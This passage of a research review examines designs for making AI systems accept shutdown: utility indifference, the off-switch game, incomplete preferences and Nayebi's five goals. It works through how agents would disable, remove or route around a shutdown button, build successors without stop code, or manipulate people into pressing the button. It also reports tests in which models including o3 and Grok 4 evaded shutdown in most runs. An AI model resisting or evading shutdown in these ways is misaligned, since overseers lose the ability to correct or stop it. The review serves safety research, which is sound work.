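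Utility indifference also offsets an incentive instead of removing it. The agent's normal goal still gives it a reason to keep running, and the compensation has to cancel that reason exactly. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception on similar grounds, comparing them to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

The name makes the design harder to understand. A reader who knows only that the agent is "indifferent" to the button will probably predict that it leaves the button alone, and will be wrong about both the arm and the spare parts. A more useful description is that the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Someone sure of that would see no point in keeping the button, and if they saw an arm that presses it on tails, they would conclude that the coin was going to land heads. A reader with this description can predict the failures, so the design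 is understandable when it is explained properly.

### Rigour

The proofs take only a few lines and appear to be correct, but what they prove is weaker than it sounds. One theorem implies that the agent won't accept any loss, however small, to change the chance of a press. That resembles requirements 2 and 3, but the theorem counts losses only in the cases where nobody presses the button. In those cases, building the arm is a gain of 5, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

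The model is also much simpler than a real agent. It has one action before the button and one after it, while an agent that acts many times would need a separate compensation for every possible history. Soares and colleagues are open about these limits, and they test the design against all five requirements themselves:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Met, if $U_S$ describes a safe shutdown |
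| 2. Don't prevent a press | Not met, because the agent would remove anything that presses the button after good news |
| 3. Don't cause a press | Not met, because the agent would build the arm |
| 4. Build only agents that obey shutdown commands | Not met, because the agent won't accept even a tiny cost to make them obey |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Met, but the agent acts as if nobody will press the button |

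### Successor agents and reflective stability

The fourth failure is the hardest to repair. Suppose the agent writes software for construction machines and gains 0.1 utility by leaving out the code that stops them when someone presses the button. If someone presses it, the machines keep going, giving a $U_S$ of −1,000. The compensation then rises to 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, and the agent's total after a press is still 10.1. The compensation cancels the outcome however bad it is, so the agent leaves out the code.

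The same problem arises when an agent can rewrite itself. A design is reflectively stable if an AI that could change its own program would choose to keep the design. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein showed that Armstrong's 2010 version is not reflectively stable. If the AI judges the future by its present compensation, it will disapprove of later versions of itself that use a different amount. If it instead accounts for those later amounts, any damage to its shutdown function brings a matching increase in compensation, so it has no reason to keep that function. Yudkowsky cites spotting this flaw as an example of the skill that makes someone a strong candidate for AI safety work.

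One of several repairs researchers have tried is to have the AI treat the chance of the button being pressed as fixed, say at 25%, whatever the AI does. But suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The AI could commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and would then act as if this had cut the chance of a hit to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning.

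Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for an action that is still best when the AI uses the true chance of a press given that action. In a simple version of their rule, there may be no such action. If the AI plans to press the button when the asteroid hits, a press becomes 99% likely, and the AI would then rather press it when the asteroid misses. That plan makes a press only 1% likely, so the AI switches back. Their full proposal treats the press as set from outside, so the AI gains nothing by tying it to other events. According to Arbital, such an AI would probably misjudge the real world, because it would ignore what it could learn from a press about everything else.

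None of these repairs clearly solves the problem of successor agents, and Soares and colleagues explain why it is so hard to solve. An agent that acts exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$ before a press can't use any resources to preserve its shutdown function, so requirement 5, read literally, conflicts with requirement 4. Somebody has to decide how much the agent should use. Setting no limit would also be a bad choice, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

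### The off-switch game

A commenter on Arbital's article objected that utility indifference treats only the symptoms, and that an AI should accept correction out of something like intellectual humility. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a design of this kind. The robot tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let the person decide.

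Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows the plan's value $V$ and always decides correctly, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, asking can't be worse, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[V], 0).$$

The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch, which utility indifference couldn't provide.

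The result depends on how good the person's decisions are. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $q$, asking is worth $7 - 13q$, so the robot should ask only if $q$ is below about 46%. If the robot becomes 99% sure the plan is good, $q$ has to be below about 2%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, since a robot that is too certain has less reason to let people switch it off and one that is too uncertain asks too often to be useful.

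The proof also assumes that the robot's picture of what people might want is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer's mistake makes that picture wrong. (CIRL is the theory of learning people's goals on which the game is based.) In one example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and believes that the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are better than stopping, so the robot goes ahead even if a person tells it to shut down. The plan is really worth −50 half the time, so this causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robots can gain in all the other cases together.

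Hard-wiring the robot to obey the button solves the problem in this example only until the robot finds a way to avoid the places where the button works. Carey then added a version of Armstrong's compensation. The faulty robot accepted shutdown if the detour brought a small loss and took the detour if it brought a small gain, just as in the toy case. Making the robot defer whenever it is indifferent doesn't help much, because it would then defer almost all the time and lose the autonomy that made it useful.

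Smitha Milli and three of the four researchers who devised the off-switch game had proposed a partial answer. Their robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying permanently if it proves bad at predicting people's orders. Carey replied that a robot that confuses two actions could pass this test and still do the wrong one every time. He wanted a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program is wrong, and he thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same theory.

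Yudkowsky's main objection is the problem of fully updated deference. The robot asks people only because they know something it doesn't. It could instead learn all it can by observing them, and then it would have no reason to defer. Soares and colleagues made a similar point in 2015. An agent that wants to maximise people's inner satisfaction might not know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only about people's favourite colour.

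Defenders of the approach reply that a robot which has learned what people really want no longer needs to defer to them. This is true, but it makes safety depend on the robot learning correctly, and people want an off switch mainly in case it hasn't.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that shutdown problems follow from quite ordinary assumptions about preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out six of them, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares about tampering with the button only because of the results. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will cause one.

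Thornley's solution is an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run, though it has ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. This differs from indifference, since an agent that values two options at exactly 10 will choose whichever one gains an extra 0.1. But a few more dollars in pay usually won't settle the choice for someone who has no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician.

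This may not be enough for the toy case, however. Removing the button raises the value of a full-length run from 10 to 10.1, and the agent does have a preference between two full-length runs. If it compares plans one length at a time, it could still choose to remove the button. An author who relies on incomplete preferences therefore has to explain how the agent chooses between gambles.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in small grid worlds, where touching a button makes the game last longer. The reward encourages the agents to make each length equally likely and to collect as many coins as possible in the time they have. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures. But an agent that could end a game after two steps or extend it to five would choose the extension about half the time, so the experiments don't show that it lets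 people decide when it shuts down.

Thorstad makes two objections. First, he thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. An AI that cares about people's wishes might also stop when asked, and an urgent request would be evidence that continuing is dangerous. Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train an AI to be averse to tampering. Thorstad answers that this training is needed only if the AI would otherwise be willing to risk a catastrophe after people have told it to stop, and that nobody has shown that it would.

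His second objection is that the training makes agents less useful. Even if staying for five steps would bring a thousand extra coins, the agent would leave after two steps half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, which would count all the coins. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

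*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game. It models the shutdown problem as a game in which a robot assists a person, and requires that preferences about the shutdown instruction not depend on preferences about the robot's other actions.

### Nayebi's five goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate goals instead of one. In order of importance, the agent should wait for approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. The goals are weighted so that the safety goals count for more than any possible gain from the task. This solves the toy case, since losing the off switch always outweighs a saving of 0.1. Any agents that the original agent creates must inherit the same goals.

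Nayebi calls this the "first complete formal solution" to corrigibility in the off-switch game. His first theorem covers a single round and assumes that the goals and weights are exactly right. The agent then always waits for approval, never lies and leaves the switch working, even if the person makes mistakes. To show that people will be better off, he also assumes that they switch the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping. The agent asks before every action, so Carey's worry about lost autonomy applies too.

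Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to goals that the agent has learned imperfectly. Its conditions are much stricter than they first appear. Let $\gamma$ be how much the agent values a reward one step from now compared with the same reward today, and let $\alpha_4$ be the weight on avoiding irreversible effects. One of the theorem's safety margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, and it has to be larger than $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a sum of weights that is itself more than $4\alpha_4$. This is possible only if

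$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}.$$

The agent must therefore value a reward ten steps away at less than one three-billionth of the same reward now. An agent that short-sighted has little reason to resist shutdown anyway. The limit of one ninth holds for any weights Nayebi could choose, so widening the gaps between them for agents that look further ahead, as he suggests, would not raise it.

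The claim that people will be better off over many rounds has a similar problem. As the paper defines its terms, the agent's worst expected result in any round must be at least as good as the best possible result in a single round. Even if every round reached that maximum, the theorem would allow no error. The abstract also describes the learning error as an average, while the theorem limits the largest error in any history, which developers can seldom measure.

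There seems to be no published critique of the proposal yet, but an older objection applies to it. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with a reason to mislead people will look for ways to do so that its penalty for deception doesn't cover. Nayebi's truthfulness goal punishes false statements, so an agent could mislead people with a selection of true ones and not be penalized. He responds to such problems by saying that the remaining work is ordinary machine learning, such as collecting better data for measuring each goal. He also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever become unsafe, and recommends repeated checks over limited periods instead.

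### Other recent work

Some researchers would make the AI want to shut down. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues that such an AI would act as a tripwire, because it would shut down as soon as it worked out how to escape human control. This is the toy case with a very large reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, a problem Goldstein considers less serious than they did.

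*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests putting the button between two barriers, the inner one easier to break than the outer. The AI should then reach the button before it can escape. A proof that this works would have to assume that the AI doesn't become able to break both barriers at the same time, that it has the goal its makers intended, and that people don't just carry on as before after a shutdown.

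Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues also tested 13 trained models by giving them maths problems and telling them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. As Thorstad reports, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down. The models may therefore have been trying to finish their task rather than to survive. None of them faced a case where continuing would do serious harm. These results are limited evidence of how a more capable AI would behave, but they show that people can't assume an AI will comply with a shutdown.

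### How long the flaws took to find

Armstrong published his design in 2010, and the main flaws were in print by January 2015. His original paper had warned that a self-improving AI might not keep its indifference. The 2015 paper both proposed its version and identified that version's flaws. Carey's counterexamples came about ten months after the off-switch game. The basic objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty had appeared nearly two years before the game, so a search of earlier work would have found it. Thorstad's criticism of incomplete preferences appeared about a year after Thornley's 2025 paper on them. Nayebi's proposal has been public since July 2025, and finding the limit on $\gamma$ takes only a few lines of algebra.

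Many of the critics came from one small group. Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky all worked at MIRI, which also supported Carey's research. They were good at finding this kind of flaw, but they may have shared blind spots. Thorstad questions whether these agents would resist shutdown at all, a doubt that someone with their assumptions would be less likely to raise.

### Verdict

Utility indifference isn't sound for an AI that can rewrite itself, build other agents or tamper with its shutdown button. The failures follow from the formula as written, and no known repair gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown function while it otherwise purely maximises its normal goal. The flaw is therefore fatal to the safety claim, and the formula that estimates soundness after a search finds no flaws isn't needed. The claim might hold for an agent without these abilities, but an ordinary off switch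 would probably work on that agent too.

The later designs need separate verdicts:

| Design | Verdict | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Not sound as a last resort, because it fails when the robot's model of people is wrong | The robot keeps its off switch despite errors in that model |
| Incomplete preferences | Open, with evidence only from small grid worlds | More capable agents keep a button even when removing it would help them |
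| Nayebi's five goals | Proved for one round with exact goals, open for agents that plan ahead | A proof covers values of $\gamma$ close to 1 and errors that developers can measure |

Under the presumption of failure, the open questions count against these designs. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still calls it an unsolved problem to build an agent that is stably indifferent to correction. A developer who claims in a safety case that "we can always switch it off" therefore can't support that claim with any of these designs for a highly capable AI, and has to show instead that the AI can't interfere with the switch.
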